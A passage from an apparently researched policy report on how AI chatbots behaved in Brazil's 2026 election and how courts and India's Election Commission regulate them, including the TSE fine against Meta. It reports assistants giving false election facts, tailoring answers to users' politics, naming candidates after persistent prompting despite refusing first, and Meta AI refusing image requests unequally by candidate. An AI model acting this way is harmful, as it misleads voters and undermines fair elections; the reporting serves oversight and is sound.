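The advocacy group Eko focused more on accuracy. Between 24 June and 1 July it put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, using three fictional voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one with no stated preference. The questions covered voting rules, candidates, conspiracy theories and election news. Eko checked the answers against electoral law, court decisions, official information and press reports.

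*Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos* (Lopes, 2026) reports that Meta AI was partly or completely wrong in 24% of its answers, ChatGPT and Grok in 12%, and Gemini in 8%. If these percentages are out of 25 questions, Meta AI made six errors and Gemini two. Two equally accurate assistants would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the ranking is less reliable than it looks. The finding that all four made mistakes about an election is more secure.

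Eko also found that the assistants recommended candidates. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) lists the study in a database of AI incidents. The newspaper Correio Braziliense ran its own check in August and found differences between the platforms.

ITS Rio found fewer errors than Eko, in about 4% of answers in both March and May, perhaps because most of its questions were about who was running and who was best. The worst error came in March, when Perplexity told a user that Brazil would have no presidential election in 2026. The errors in May were mostly out-of-date facts, such as a candidate's former party. Counting errors also takes judgement. ITS Rio's May report reproduces an answer in which Claude said that the October 2026 election was not "this year" and added that the year was 2026, but ITS Rio did not include it among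 the three errors it listed.

Such errors can affect a campaign, particularly when politicians send voters to chatbots. In April Flávio Bolsonaro urged his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is". A few weeks earlier, AFP's fact-checkers had found that Grok's answers treated a fake photograph of him with a banker under investigation for fraud as real, and gave a date for the meeting it appeared to show.

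An assistant can also mislead while getting its facts right. *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral* (Mori, 2026) reports that the research centre InternetLab found generative AI tools reinforcing distrust in Brazil's electoral system. The ban does not address this, because an answer can cast doubt on voting machines without favouring any candidate.

### Partisan tilt

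Tilt is harder to measure than error because there is often no correct answer. The Dutch data protection authority dealt with this well in October 2025, shortly before a general election. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat the views of fictional voters and asked which party suited them. The authority knew which party matched each set of views, so it could tell when an assistant chose the wrong one.

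The assistants put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56% of cases. They almost never put the Christian Democrats first, even for voters whose views exactly matched the party's positions. The Christian Democrats won 18 of the 150 seats a few days later. The authority advised voters not to use chatbots for voting advice.

This is good evidence that assistants can be bad at matching voters to parties, but it does not show a simple preference for the left or the right. The assistants seem to have sorted voters into two camps and recommended the best-known party in each. A Brazilian assistant could do something similar by recommending Flávio Bolsonaro to every conservative and leaving out Caiado and Zema.

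*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025), an academic audit of the 2025 German election, found that language models leaned left. Their responses to the 38 statements in Wahl-O-Mat, the official voting quiz, agreed on average with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time and with right-wing parties about 30% of the time. The audit also tested two AI tools built to inform voters about party positions. One misstated those positions in a quarter of cases and the other in more than half. These errors are arguably worse for voters than the political lean, because voters ask about parties' views far more often than they ask for a model's own.

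An assistant's tilt can also depend on who is asking. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas tested 21 language models and found that all of them shifted their answers towards the user's bias. Eko also found that some assistants changed their answers to suit the fictional voter's politics. An assistant like this might favour Lula with left-wing users and Flávio Bolsonaro with right-wing users. Its answers would look balanced on average, but it could still break the ban in both kinds of conversation.

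### What changed before the vote

On 2 September the TSE's advisory unit on disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasts this assessment with a study of eight chatbots, published later that month, which found that the right prompt could get a chatbot to pick a candidate after it had refused.

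Panho (2026), in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*, describes a much larger set of tests, with 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers from Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Grok. In these tests, too, assistants suggested candidates. The conversations averaged about 11 answers each, which makes them more realistic than single questions, since few people who want advice give up after one refusal.

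Two days before the first round, the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute, published another survey. It found that assistants avoided recommending anyone but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz (2026) notes in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* that this order does not indicate a political preference.

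That caution is sensible, because an assistant could list Lula first without preferring him. He was the sitting president, he led many of the polls, and his ballot number, 13, comes before Flávio Bolsonaro's 22. Alphabetical order doesn't explain the pattern, since it would put Flávio Bolsonaro first. Still, a candidate who comes second in nearly every answer has some reason to complain under a rule against "prioritising" candidates. Providers could easily remove the problem by putting the names in random order.

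Assistants probably became more careful about direct requests between April and October. AFP got three of them to rank candidates by asking one simple question, whereas FGV found that they avoided recommendations. But the two tests used different questions and counted different things, and the September studies suggest that persistent users could still get assistants to name a candidate. ITS Rio's series shows no improvement up to July.

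ITS Rio has since built a better resource, an archive of assistants' answers about the races for president and governor. It collects answers every day, and researchers, journalists and public bodies can ask for access. Because the questions stay the same, they could check whether answers changed when providers filed their compliance plans in August. An important weakness is that ITS Rio collects the answers through the providers' APIs, which may leave out the instructions, search settings and memory that shape what a voter sees in the app.

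### Why the same test can give different results

Results differ partly because of randomness in a model's word choices, but also because of the question's wording and the user's history. An assistant that refuses to say whom to vote for may still say which candidate is best on crime. ITS Rio used new accounts to keep history from affecting its results, but new accounts are less typical, since many users have told their assistant a good deal about themselves.

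Answers also vary because assistants search the web. When ITS Rio asked who would make the best governor of Bahia, Meta AI included a section on what people were saying on social networks and repeated the slogans of each candidate's supporters. Its answer could change with the day's posts, and a campaign could try to influence it by posting more.

Providers also update their products without announcing every change. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models on a near-daily schedule from July to November 2024. The answers changed over time and with the user's stated background. An extreme example comes from Brazil, where Meta AI switched from refusing election questions to ranking candidates in every answer. By May it was the worst of the seven assistants, but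 a court relying on the March test would still have considered it the safest.

### What a clean result proves

If a tester asks an assistant for a recommendation 300 times and it never gives one, it may still do so occasionally, and we can calculate how often it might.

If the true rate of recommendations is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05:

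(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

So the true rate could still be about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs.

A 1% rate can mean a lot of recommendations in a country the size of Brazil. Michelotti and Dourado report about 140 million ChatGPT messages a day there. If one in a thousand asked which candidate to choose (an assumed share, not a measured one), ChatGPT would receive 140,000 such questions a day. It could then recommend a candidate up to 1,400 times a day without contradicting the clean test. Over the seven weeks of official campaigning before the first round, that would add up to as many as 69,000 recommendations. If the real share is ten times smaller, so is the total.

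Small tests often miss rare failures. An assistant that recommends a candidate in 1% of its answers would pass an 11-question test about nine times out of ten.

The calculation also depends on the runs being independent and typical of what voters ask. Sending one question 300 times from one account on one afternoon reveals little about how the assistant would answer other wordings, or the same question a week later. It is better to spread the runs over many wordings, accounts and days, even if the total stays the same.

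Grading mistakes can also distort the results. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will report about six false breaches in 300 such answers. If the grader misses real recommendations, a clean result is even weaker evidence that the assistant doesn't make them.

### What a regulator would need

One authentic answer may be enough to show that an assistant broke the ban once. The court needs proof that nobody edited the conversation, and it needs the full conversation because the user may have told the assistant earlier to play a partisan character.

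The TSE needs to know how often a product's answers breach the rules to show that the product has a general problem, or that a provider has fixed one. The tester should define a breach before collecting answers, and should count errors, bias and recommendations separately. Lists of candidates in poll order also need a separate category until the TSE decides whether they are lawful. The TSE could settle that question more easily than any researcher, and its decision might remove much of the gap between its staff's praise and ITS Rio's 90% figure.

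The tester should use the product that voters use, in Portuguese and from Brazil, and record the date, the model, the account's history and any web pages the assistant cites. The tester should ask both blunt and indirect questions, continue some conversations after a refusal, and keep some questions secret so that providers can't fix only the answers being tested. If an assistant completes about 3,000 runs without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate is 0.1%. Software can collect that many answers quickly, but grading them takes longer. At least two people should grade a sample without knowing which assistant wrote each answer, and report how often they disagreed.

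The Dutch method of testing for tilt would work in Brazil with a few changes. Presidential candidates file their programmes with the TSE, so a tester could invent voters whose views match each programme and see whether the assistant treats them alike. Under the ban, the assistant should refuse to match any of these voters with a candidate, and a refusal rate that differed by candidate would be evidence of favouritism. The tester should also ask the same question about each candidate's record and compare the answers.

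Providers run their own stress tests, but they choose the questions and the court keeps the detailed results secret. ITS Rio is independent of the providers, and under an agreement with the federal prosecution service, MPF (2026), prosecutors receive its reports and contact providers about breaches. NDI's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, a guide for nonpartisan election observers, has a chapter on monitoring chatbots as sources of voter information. The guide argues that local observers are better placed than foreign ones to monitor generative AI because they understand how people talk online. That would help them word test questions as a voter in Recife would.

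Providers should get the answers and a short time to respond before a regulator acts, since they can check their logs for an unusual setting or a temporary fault. The tester should repeat the test after any fix and after each major update, because a result from an old model is weak evidence of how its replacement will answer.

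## Court orders and fines

If a test shows that an assistant favours a candidate, someone still has to take the result to court. In Brazil, the usual route is the representação, a fast-track complaint under article 96 of the Elections Law. Congress created it in 1997, when most campaign disputes concerned posters and broadcasts that a judge could examine directly. In October 2026, President Lula's coalition used it against Meta's Brazilian company. Most of the case concerned feeds and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but part concerned Meta AI, and the court ordered Meta to change how the assistant treated the two candidates.

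### How a complaint proceeds

Parties, federations, coalitions, candidates and electoral prosecutors can file a complaint under article 96, but voters can't. If an assistant tells the voter in Recife whom to choose, that voter can send a screenshot to a party or a prosecutor but can't bring the case. This is awkward for a rule about private answers, because the voter is the only person who saw the answer.

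The law gives the defendant 48 hours to respond and the judge another 24 hours to decide. The losing side then has 24 hours to appeal, the other side has 24 hours to reply, and the full court has 48 hours to rule. If everyone used all their time, the case would take seven days. During the campaign, these deadlines run through weekends and holidays.

To make this speed possible, complainants have to submit their evidence with the complaint, which for online material normally includes the address of the post. TSE's *Boas Práticas de Contencioso Eleitoral*, training material on the court's website, describes the exact URL as essential for removing anything from Facebook, Instagram or Threads. An assistant's answer usually has no public address, so a complainant would have to use a screen recording, or ask a notary to watch the conversation and certify it, which Brazilian courts accept as evidence.

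A judge can also issue an urgent order before deciding the case, if the complaint looks plausible and waiting would cause harm. At the TSE, a single justice can issue the order, and the full court then votes on whether to keep it. In August 2026, for example, the Liberal Party (PL) complained about AI content on the Instagram profile of Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy. Justice André Mendonça granted part of the party's request for an urgent order, and the full court unanimously endorsed his decision on 14 August.

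The judge can attach a daily fine to an urgent order, starting when the defendant misses the deadline.

The full court's decision is almost always final. The constitution allows an appeal to the Supreme Federal Court only on limited grounds, mainly that the decision violates the constitution, and the losing side has three days to file.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Normally, the side that makes an accusation has to prove it. The TSE's March 2026 resolution allows a judge to reverse this burden in disputes about AI content. For example, if a candidate claims that a suspicious recording imitates their voice, a judge could require the campaign that published it to show where it came from, instead of requiring the candidate to prove that it was fake.

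Article 373 of Brazil's Civil Procedure Code already lets judges shift the burden of proof to one side when it can get the evidence much more easily than the other. The judge must give reasons and allow that side a chance to produce the evidence, and may not demand proof that would be impossible or excessively difficult to supply.

There is a strong case for moving the burden of proof to the provider in disputes about an assistant, because the provider has the conversation logs, system instructions and filter settings, while the complainant has a few screenshots. But the judge would need to choose carefully what the provider must prove. No provider can prove that its assistant never favours a candidate, since even 300 clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. It can prove narrower facts, such as how often the assistant refused requests about each candidate in a given week, or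 which instructions it was using on a given day.

The rule is also harder to apply to assistants than to published videos, because "AI content" most naturally means a particular image, recording or text. A complaint that an assistant treats two candidates differently is about a pattern across thousands of answers, each of which might be harmless by itself.

### The complaint against Meta

Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro advanced to the run-off on 25 October. Lula's coalition, Brasil Pronto pra Mais, filed a complaint against Facebook Serviços Online do Brasil, and Flávio Bolsonaro joined the case as an interested third party. According to TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, the coalition alleged that Meta was selectively limiting the reach of its posts and those of others in its political camp. It also accused Meta of failing in its electoral duties on advertising, networks of fake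 profiles, labels for synthetic content and its AI assistant.

As evidence against Meta AI, the coalition gave the court tests from 13 October in which the assistant refused to make images favourable to Lula but made campaign images for Flávio Bolsonaro. *TSE proíbe Meta de restringir conteúdos de Lula e Flávio* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, reports that Meta called this a one-off fault and said it had already fixed it. The company added that it had temporarily stopped its systems from generating images of candidates to comply with electoral rules.

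The coalition complained that the assistant would do free design work for one campaign's supporters but not for the other's. The complaint was not about advice on whom to vote for.

### The urgent order and its seventeen directions

Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze issued an urgent order on 15 October, two days after the tests, granting part of the coalition's request. Sputnik Brasil reports that he found no proof that Meta had deliberately manipulated its systems. He accepted that Meta AI's controls had failed but lacked enough evidence to conclude that the failure was intentional or recurrent. He gave Meta 24 hours to correct its systems and set a fine of R$500,000 for each day of non-compliance. On the same day, the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, met Meta's representatives to discuss the assistant.

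The full court voted the next day. By the evening, four of the seven justices had voted to keep the order, according to aRede's *TSE tem maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos* (2026). A few hours later, Richter reported in *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos* (2026) that the court had kept it.

The order contained seventeen directions, which applied until the end of the run-off. The table groups the main ones by subject and adds what Bellizze concluded about each in November.

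| Subject | What Meta had to do | Finding in November |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds | Stop reducing the reach of political content, except where the rules allow it | Partly met; Meta gave only general statements that it treated both sides equally |
| Feeds | Keep only the campaigns' official profiles out of recommendations, not other people's | Met |
| Advertisements | Lift mistaken restrictions on the coalition's advertising account and deliver the promotion it had paid for | Met |
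| Advertisements | Suspend election advertisements from buyers with no right to place them | Met late; about a fifth of the entries in Meta's report were incomplete |
| Advertisements | Have people review restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts | Partly met |
| Advertisements | Switch off paid promotion at the legal deadline | Not proved |
| Fake profiles | Finish investigating 255 suspicious profiles | Met late |
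| Synthetic content | Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Met |
| Synthetic content | Repair the labelling system | Not proved |
| Meta AI | Apply identical criteria to both candidates | Partly met |
| Information | Explain within 48 hours what it had done | Not met |
| Information | Supply technical data on reach, delivery and the assistant's filters | Partly met |

Little of the order concerned Meta's AI assistant. Only one direction governed how Meta AI treated the candidates, and part of another required information about its filters. The directions on synthetic content covered posts on Meta's networks, including images that people may have made with other companies' tools.

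Bellizze based the directions on article 9-D, the 2024 rule that makes companies protect the integrity of the election on their services. He reasoned that the court was telling Meta to refrain from certain practices and to correct its tools, without interfering in what anyone said. This reasoning is convincing for most of the directions, but less clearly so for the one on Meta AI, because an assistant's criteria determine which pictures it makes. That direction was at least neutral between the candidates.

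Meta could comply by granting equivalent requests for both candidates or by refusing both. Refusing was much safer, because a realistic AI image of a candidate can count as a deepfake when someone uses it as propaganda, and an assistant that helped both campaigns equally might have helped both break the law. Refusing everybody was also the simplest way to comply, as it was with the recommendation ban.

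### From the order to the fine

Meta told the court that it was treating the two candidates equally, but Bellizze wanted proof. On 19 October, Jordão (2026) reported in *TSE manda a Meta comprovar que dá igualdade de tratamento* that a further order required Meta to demonstrate equal treatment, with a much larger daily fine. The daily fine rose from R$500,000 to R$1 million on 20 October.

The order expired with Brazil's run-off on 25 October, and Meta sent the court a consolidated report only after that. Bellizze ruled that the report could not replace the explanation due within 48 hours of the original order, which would have let the court correct any problems during the campaign. He also ruled that the case would continue after the election because the court still had to determine whether Meta had obeyed the order.

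His November opinion found that Meta had met some of the directions, met others late or only in part, and ignored the 48-hour deadline. *TSE condena Meta a pagar multa de R$ 7,5 milhões* (Alves, 2026) reports that the company replaced some of the court's deadlines with its own and provided information in a foreign language, in fragments or as generic answers. Some of the reports were in English, according to *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Macia, 2026).

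On 10 November the full court adopted the opinion unanimously and fined Meta R$7.5 million. The sum covers nine days:

- **17 to 19 October:** three days at R$500,000, or R$1.5 million.
- **20 to 25 October:** six days at R$1 million, or R$6 million.

Macia reports that the court refused the coalition's requests to raise the fine to R$10 million and to find Meta in contempt. Bellizze wrote that finding deliberate bias would require robust evidence of intent, which the coalition would have to produce in a different kind of case.

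Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) reports that the daily fine goes to the public fund that finances political parties, not to the coalition. Under ordinary civil procedure, it would go to the side that won the order. The headline's phrase "for unequal treatment" is misleading, because the court fined Meta for disobeying its orders.

The press had reported no appeal by 12 November. On the day of the judgment, the Federal Police opened an inquiry into suspected foreign interference in the election. According to Alves, Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Federal Court ordered the inquiry, which will also examine whether platforms, including Meta's, manipulated their algorithms to help or harm candidates.

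The R$7.5 million fine is far more than the R$30,000 maximum for unlawful online propaganda under the Elections Law. It is still less than 1% of Meta's average daily revenue in 2024, which was about US$450 million. Bellizze considered the fine proportionate to the company's means, which is hard to dispute, but a company could reasonably choose to pay it rather than reveal how its systems work in the middle of a campaign. The fine probably matters more as a warning that the court will count every day of delay and quickly double the rate.

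Bellizze set the fine based on Meta's conduct as a whole, without assigning an amount to each direction, so it is impossible to say how much of it was for Meta AI.

### What the court learned about Meta AI

In the case, Meta's own data showed that Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests relating to one candidate and 98.1% of those relating to the other before the company corrected the assistant. Macia identifies these as requests for images and the candidates as Flávio Bolsonaro and Lula, respectively.

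The gap looks even larger if we compare the share of requests that Meta AI granted, which was 75.3% for Flávio Bolsonaro and 1.9% for Lula. Bolsonaro's supporters were therefore about forty times as likely to get their picture. This seems inconsistent with Meta's description of a one-off fault, although a single mistake in a filter could affect many requests.

Meta told the court that it meant to block all images of candidates. If so, the figures suggest that the block worked almost perfectly for Lula but failed three times out of four for Flávio Bolsonaro, and that Meta needed to block more images of Bolsonaro rather than allow more of Lula.

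This could have innocent explanations. "Lula" in a political request nearly always refers to the president, while millions of Brazilians have his rival's first name or surname, or know someone who does. If the assistant filters requests by candidthe candidates' names, an engineer might have made the filter for the rival's name weaker to avoid blocking pictures of other people called Flávio. Users may also have asked for different things about each candidate, and an assistant may properly refuse more requests about the one people more often want to insult. It is also possible that somebody at Meta wanted to help one side. It is impossible to tell from the percentages which explanation is correct.

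According to Macia, Bellizze acknowledged that Meta had taken steps to reduce the difference, but found that the company had not proved identical treatment. This conclusion is reasonable given the urgent order, which meant that Meta had to show it had complied. In practice, the order had most of the effect of reversing the burden of proof. A complainant would have had a much harder time proving continuing bias in the repaired assistant.

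The fine on Meta concerned directions based on article 9-D, not a breach of the recommendation ban, and the requests were for pictures rather than advice. However, the ban's general clause forbids an assistant to favour or disfavour a candidate in any form, which seems broad enough to cover an assistant that makes campaign images for only one side. A judgment on that basis would have helped providers understand the ban, but the hard cases remain unresolved.

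### Inquiries without a complaint

Electoral prosecutors opened an inquiry into generative AI companies in September 2026. An inquiry has an advantage over a complaint because prosecutors can demand documents from private companies and gather evidence before the seven-day timetable starts. They can also compare several assistants at once, whereas a campaign will usually complain only about the one that seems to be hurting it.

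Prosecutors have received conflicting evidence about the assistants. TSE staff had praised the assistants to them, but the file of a federal prosecution procedure that began in 2025 contains the critical May report by ITS Rio. Before filing a complaint based on this material, a prosecutor would have to decide which kinds of ranking break the ban.

In October the TSE also ordered X and Meta to provide information within 24 hours. That deadline works well for facts a company can look up, such as when it changed a filter or how many requests its assistant refused. It works less well for explanations, because a company may have to run experiments to learn why its model treats two names differently. A hurried answer is likely to be the kind of general statement that Bellizze later found inadequate.

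Demanding information is one of the most useful things the court can do, whether through an urgent order or direct regulatory supervision. Without such a demand, the coalition would have had only its tests from 13 October, and nobody outside Meta would have seen the two refusal rates.

### A complaint procedure without experts

Article 96 is poorly suited to disputes about how an AI model behaves. Bellizze states in the TSE document that the procedure does not allow expert examination, complex technical proof or lengthy evidence-gathering. When he checked whether Meta had complied, he relied on the documents in the case, including the confidential ones, and carried out no technical investigation.

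A quick ruling is sensible in an old-fashioned propaganda case, because a judge can watch the video, and waiting a month for expert reports would give it time to harm the election. A claim that an assistant favours a candidate is harder to judge quickly, because it depends on repeated tests and careful grading.

Detecting a very large bias doesn't require much expertise. If Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests for Flávio Bolsonaro and 98.1% for Lula, a campaign that made ten matching requests for each candidate would expect two or three refusals for Bolsonaro and ten for Lula, a difference any judge could see. But if an assistant refused 50% of requests for one candidate and 55% for the other, a tester would need roughly 1,600 requests per candidate to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard. The result would then depend on how the tester worded the requests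 and graded partial refusals. The other side would want its own expert to check both, which article 96 does not allow.

So the procedure will tend to catch crude failures, like a broken filter, and miss consistent but modest slants. But a modest slant in an assistant with millions of users could affect more voters than a crude failure that the provider repairs in two days.

The lack of experts can also hurt providers. A campaign could try a hundred questions, submit the five worst answers and say nothing about the rest. To respond, the provider would have 48 hours to find the conversations, reproduce the answers and show how unusual they were. Reversing the burden of proof would make this worse unless the judge also required the complainant to disclose every question it had asked.

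Brazilian law has a slower procedure for abuse of power in elections, the judicial electoral investigation, which allows witnesses and expert evidence. But the electoral courts do not accept companies as defendants in these cases, because the main penalties are removing candidates and barring people from running for office, and neither can apply to a company. The coalition could use this procedure if it had evidence that Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign had conspired with Meta, but not to find out whether a filter was badly designed.

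A judge can get around some of these limits within article 96. The judge could issue an urgent order requiring the provider to send the same 500 requests for each candidate, changing only the name, and file every answer within three days. Court staff could choose the requests and watch the test. It would not be an independent examination, since the provider would still be testing its own product, but it would give the judge much better evidence than a promise of equal treatment. It would also be easy to repeat after a repair.

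Another option is to do the technical work before anyone files a complaint. Bellizze wrote that protecting equality between candidates requires effective ways to audit platforms' algorithms. Portaria 463 already lets the court's president order a technical audit, and a complainant could attach the results as evidence. But the court may keep the results secret. In the Meta case, as Macia reports, it let Lula's campaign see the documents Meta had filed to prove its compliance, some of them only at the court's offices and without making copies, but kept the technical documents on Meta's algorithms sealed. If it treats audits the same way, campaigns will lack the evidence they need to bring a complaint about an assistant, even though the justices will have enough to judge it.

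## India and other countries: rules for campaigns, requests to companies

Most election authorities can give orders to campaigns but can only ask technology companies for help. India's Election Commission (ECI) tells parties how to label their AI videos, and relies largely on officials acting under general internet law to get posts removed. A government ministry, not the ECI, has tried to control what AI models do during Indian elections. The Philippines and South Korea punish campaigns for misusing AI. In the United States, five state officials wrote a letter when the Grok assistant gave voters false information about ballot deadlines.

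### The ECI's instructions to parties

In May 2024, during a general election, the Election Commission of India (ECI) gave parties directions on AI, which are summarised in its *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024). Parties may not publish deepfakes or patently false information, and must remove such content within three hours of learning about it. They must also warn the person responsible and report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platform. If the platform does not resolve the problem, parties can go to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that reviews platforms' decisions. The ECI based the directions on existing law and created no new offence.

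On 16 January 2025, shortly before the Delhi assembly election, the Commission also issued an advisory asking parties, their leaders, candidates and "star campaigners" (prominent speakers whom a party registers with the Commission) to label AI-made or significantly altered material as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". *Use AI transparently* (Joy, 2025) quotes the advisory as covering "any image, video, audio or other materials". "Other materials" could include text, so a party that published a leaflet written by ChatGPT arguably had to label it.

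The January advisory set no penalty. PTI's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025) describes it as asking parties to promote transparency and accountability. Criminal law was a bigger worry for campaigns. Earlier that month, Joy reports, Delhi Police had opened a case against the opposition Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) over AI videos of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Home Minister Amit Shah, both of the BJP. One video put BJP leaders' faces on the villains in a Bollywood scene. Delhi Police answers to the Home Ministry, which Shah heads. Labeling the videos as AI-generated would not necessarily have prevented the investigation.

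The ECI became more specific before the Bihar election that autumn. On 9 October it reminded parties to label AI content and promised to deal "strictly" with violations, but the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025) names no punishment. A second advisory followed on 24 October. Joy (2025), in *Contaminating level-playing field*, quotes its main requirements:

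- **Labels:** the label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or video, or the first 10% of an audio clip. In a video it goes at the top of the screen.
- **Origin:** the caption or metadata must name whoever generated the content.
- **Consent:** a campaign may not misrepresent a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way likely to deceive voters.
- **Removal:** a party must take down misleading or manipulated content on its official accounts within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report.
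- **Records:** a party must keep internal records of all its AI-generated campaign material, including who made it and when, and show them to the ECI on request.

On a phone video 1,920 pixels tall, the label would need a strip 192 pixels high across the full width. In a 30-second audio advertisement, it would take up the first three seconds. Voters would find these labels hard to miss, unlike the hidden watermarks that OpenAI describes in its Brazilian compliance plan. But the October labelling rule covers only images, audio and video. It leaves out the "other materials" covered in January, which might have included text.

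The ECI addressed the advisory to recognised parties, those that have won enough votes or seats to qualify. India also has about two thousand registered parties without this status. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reports that the duties apply to parties, candidates and campaign representatives, and that the advisory applies at every election until further orders. The ECI invoked its power under article 324 of the constitution. LatestLY (2025) adds that parties must again report fakes to platforms and take unresolved complaints to the appellate committee.

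In Bihar, the ECI treated a missing label as a breach of its Model Code of Conduct, according to Patna Press, and told election officers in all 243 constituencies to watch for violations. The Commission could therefore use the Code's penalties, such as a public reprimand or a temporary ban on campaigning. These penalties can hurt a politician in the last week of a campaign, but they have little effect on an anonymous supporter who posts a deepfake from a personal account. The three-hour removal rule doesn't cover that post either, because it applies only to official party accounts.

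### The 2026 election instructions

The ECI repeated the labelling rules for the 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry. Tamil Nadu's chief electoral officer also reminded campaigns to get political advertisements approved before running them on electronic or social media. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* (2026) explains the procedure. Recognised parties and candidates apply to a certification committee at least three days before broadcast, while unrecognised parties and other applicants apply seven days ahead. The committee decides within 48 hours, and an applicant can appeal to a state committee and then to the ECI.

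This procedure covers more people than the October advisory, since it includes unrecognised parties and private individuals who want to advertise. It also lets officials see an AI video before voters do, but only if the video is an advertisement. CEO Delhi's *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), a training presentation from Delhi's election office, explains that a political post on someone's own account does not count as an advertisement, even when a party or candidate uploads it. A campaign can therefore avoid the committee by posting the video on its own page and asking supporters to share it.

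In 2026 the ECI also directed social media platforms to act on misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of receiving notice. Unlike the labelling rules, this direction applies to companies. The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) sets no penalty for missing the deadline and refers to the Information Technology Act and its rules, so the ECI depends on internet law to punish a company.

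### Whether the ECI covers assistants' answers

None of these instruments regulates what an AI assistant may tell a voter. If a voter in Patna asks Gemini which party to support and it names one, no party has to label, remove or keep a record of the answer, because no party made or published it. Google does not need the certification committee's approval either, because the answer is not an advertisement.

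The three-hour rule for platforms comes closest to covering AI assistants. When users on X tag Grok in a public conversation, it replies with a post that everyone can see. If the reply is misleading or unlawful, it fits the Election Commission of India's description of AI-generated content on a social media platform, and an official could ask X to remove it. If Grok gives the same answer in a private chat, the official has no post to report.

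An honest recommendation is even harder for the ECI to deal with. The 2026 rule covers only content that is misleading or unlawful, and an assistant's statement to a voter that "party X best matches your views" may be neither.

Indian voters can complain more easily than Brazilians, who need a party or prosecutor to bring a case. They can use a phone app called C-Vigil to report breaches of the Model Code. According to the Election Commission of India, users made 323,099 complaints between 15 March and 19 April 2026, and officials resolved about 96% of them within the 100-minute target. But officials would have no rule to enforce if the voter in Patna sent them a screenshot of Gemini's recommendation.

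The ECI could ask the companies for voluntary changes. It invited senior officials from major social media companies to a meeting in New Delhi on 11 March 2026 to discuss misinformation and deepfakes. OpenAI's contact with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which is part of the government, is better documented than its contact with the ECI. ThePrint's *‘Thinking-aloud exercise’* reports that the ministry held an informal closed-door session on deepfakes, AI misinformation and bots with OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. The session lasted less than an hour, and the ministry did not signal imminent regulation.

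### How Indian officials get posts removed

Indian officials have two main legal routes for removing posts (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). One is section 69A of the IT Act, which lets the central government order a company to block content on specified grounds. These include national security and public order, but not fair elections. The procedure includes a review committee and written reasons. A company that disobeys an order commits a crime.

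Section 79 protects a company from liability for what its users post, but clause (3)(b) removes that protection if the company leaves unlawful material up after the government notifies it. The company can ignore the notice and defend the post in court, but few companies would take that risk for a single user's post. Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, a government portal run by a cybercrime unit in the Home Ministry.

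For elections, the Election Commission of India (ECI) uses "nodal officers", state officials with powers under the IT Act. They monitor social media for breaches of the Model Code, threats to public order and false claims about voting. When he announced the 2026 elections, Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar said these officers would have content taken down or open police cases where necessary (IANS, *CEC Gyanesh Kumar warns of tough action against misuse of AI*, 2026). By the ECI's count, they had acted on more than 11,000 posts by 19 April, or over 300 a day. That figure combines removals with police cases, clarifications and rebuttals, and it does not separate AI content from ordinary posts.

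### X's objection in April 2024

In April 2024 the ECI also sent takedown orders directly to X, covering posts by the AAP, the YSR Congress Party and two politicians, Chandrababu Naidu and Samrat Choudhary. The Commission considered the posts breaches of the Model Code, under which parties are to avoid criticism that relies on unverified allegations or concerns opponents' private lives.

X hid the posts for the rest of the election period but objected publicly, arguing that freedom of expression should protect political speech by parties and candidates. It also published the orders and asked the ECI to publish any future ones. Because X complied, no court had to decide whether the ECI could enforce the Model Code against a company.

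The episode shows that the ECI can get results from a large company without clear legal power over it. But X could hide the posts within India without changing how its service worked, while complying with an order about an assistant's answers would require changing how the assistant works.

### The February 2026 amendment

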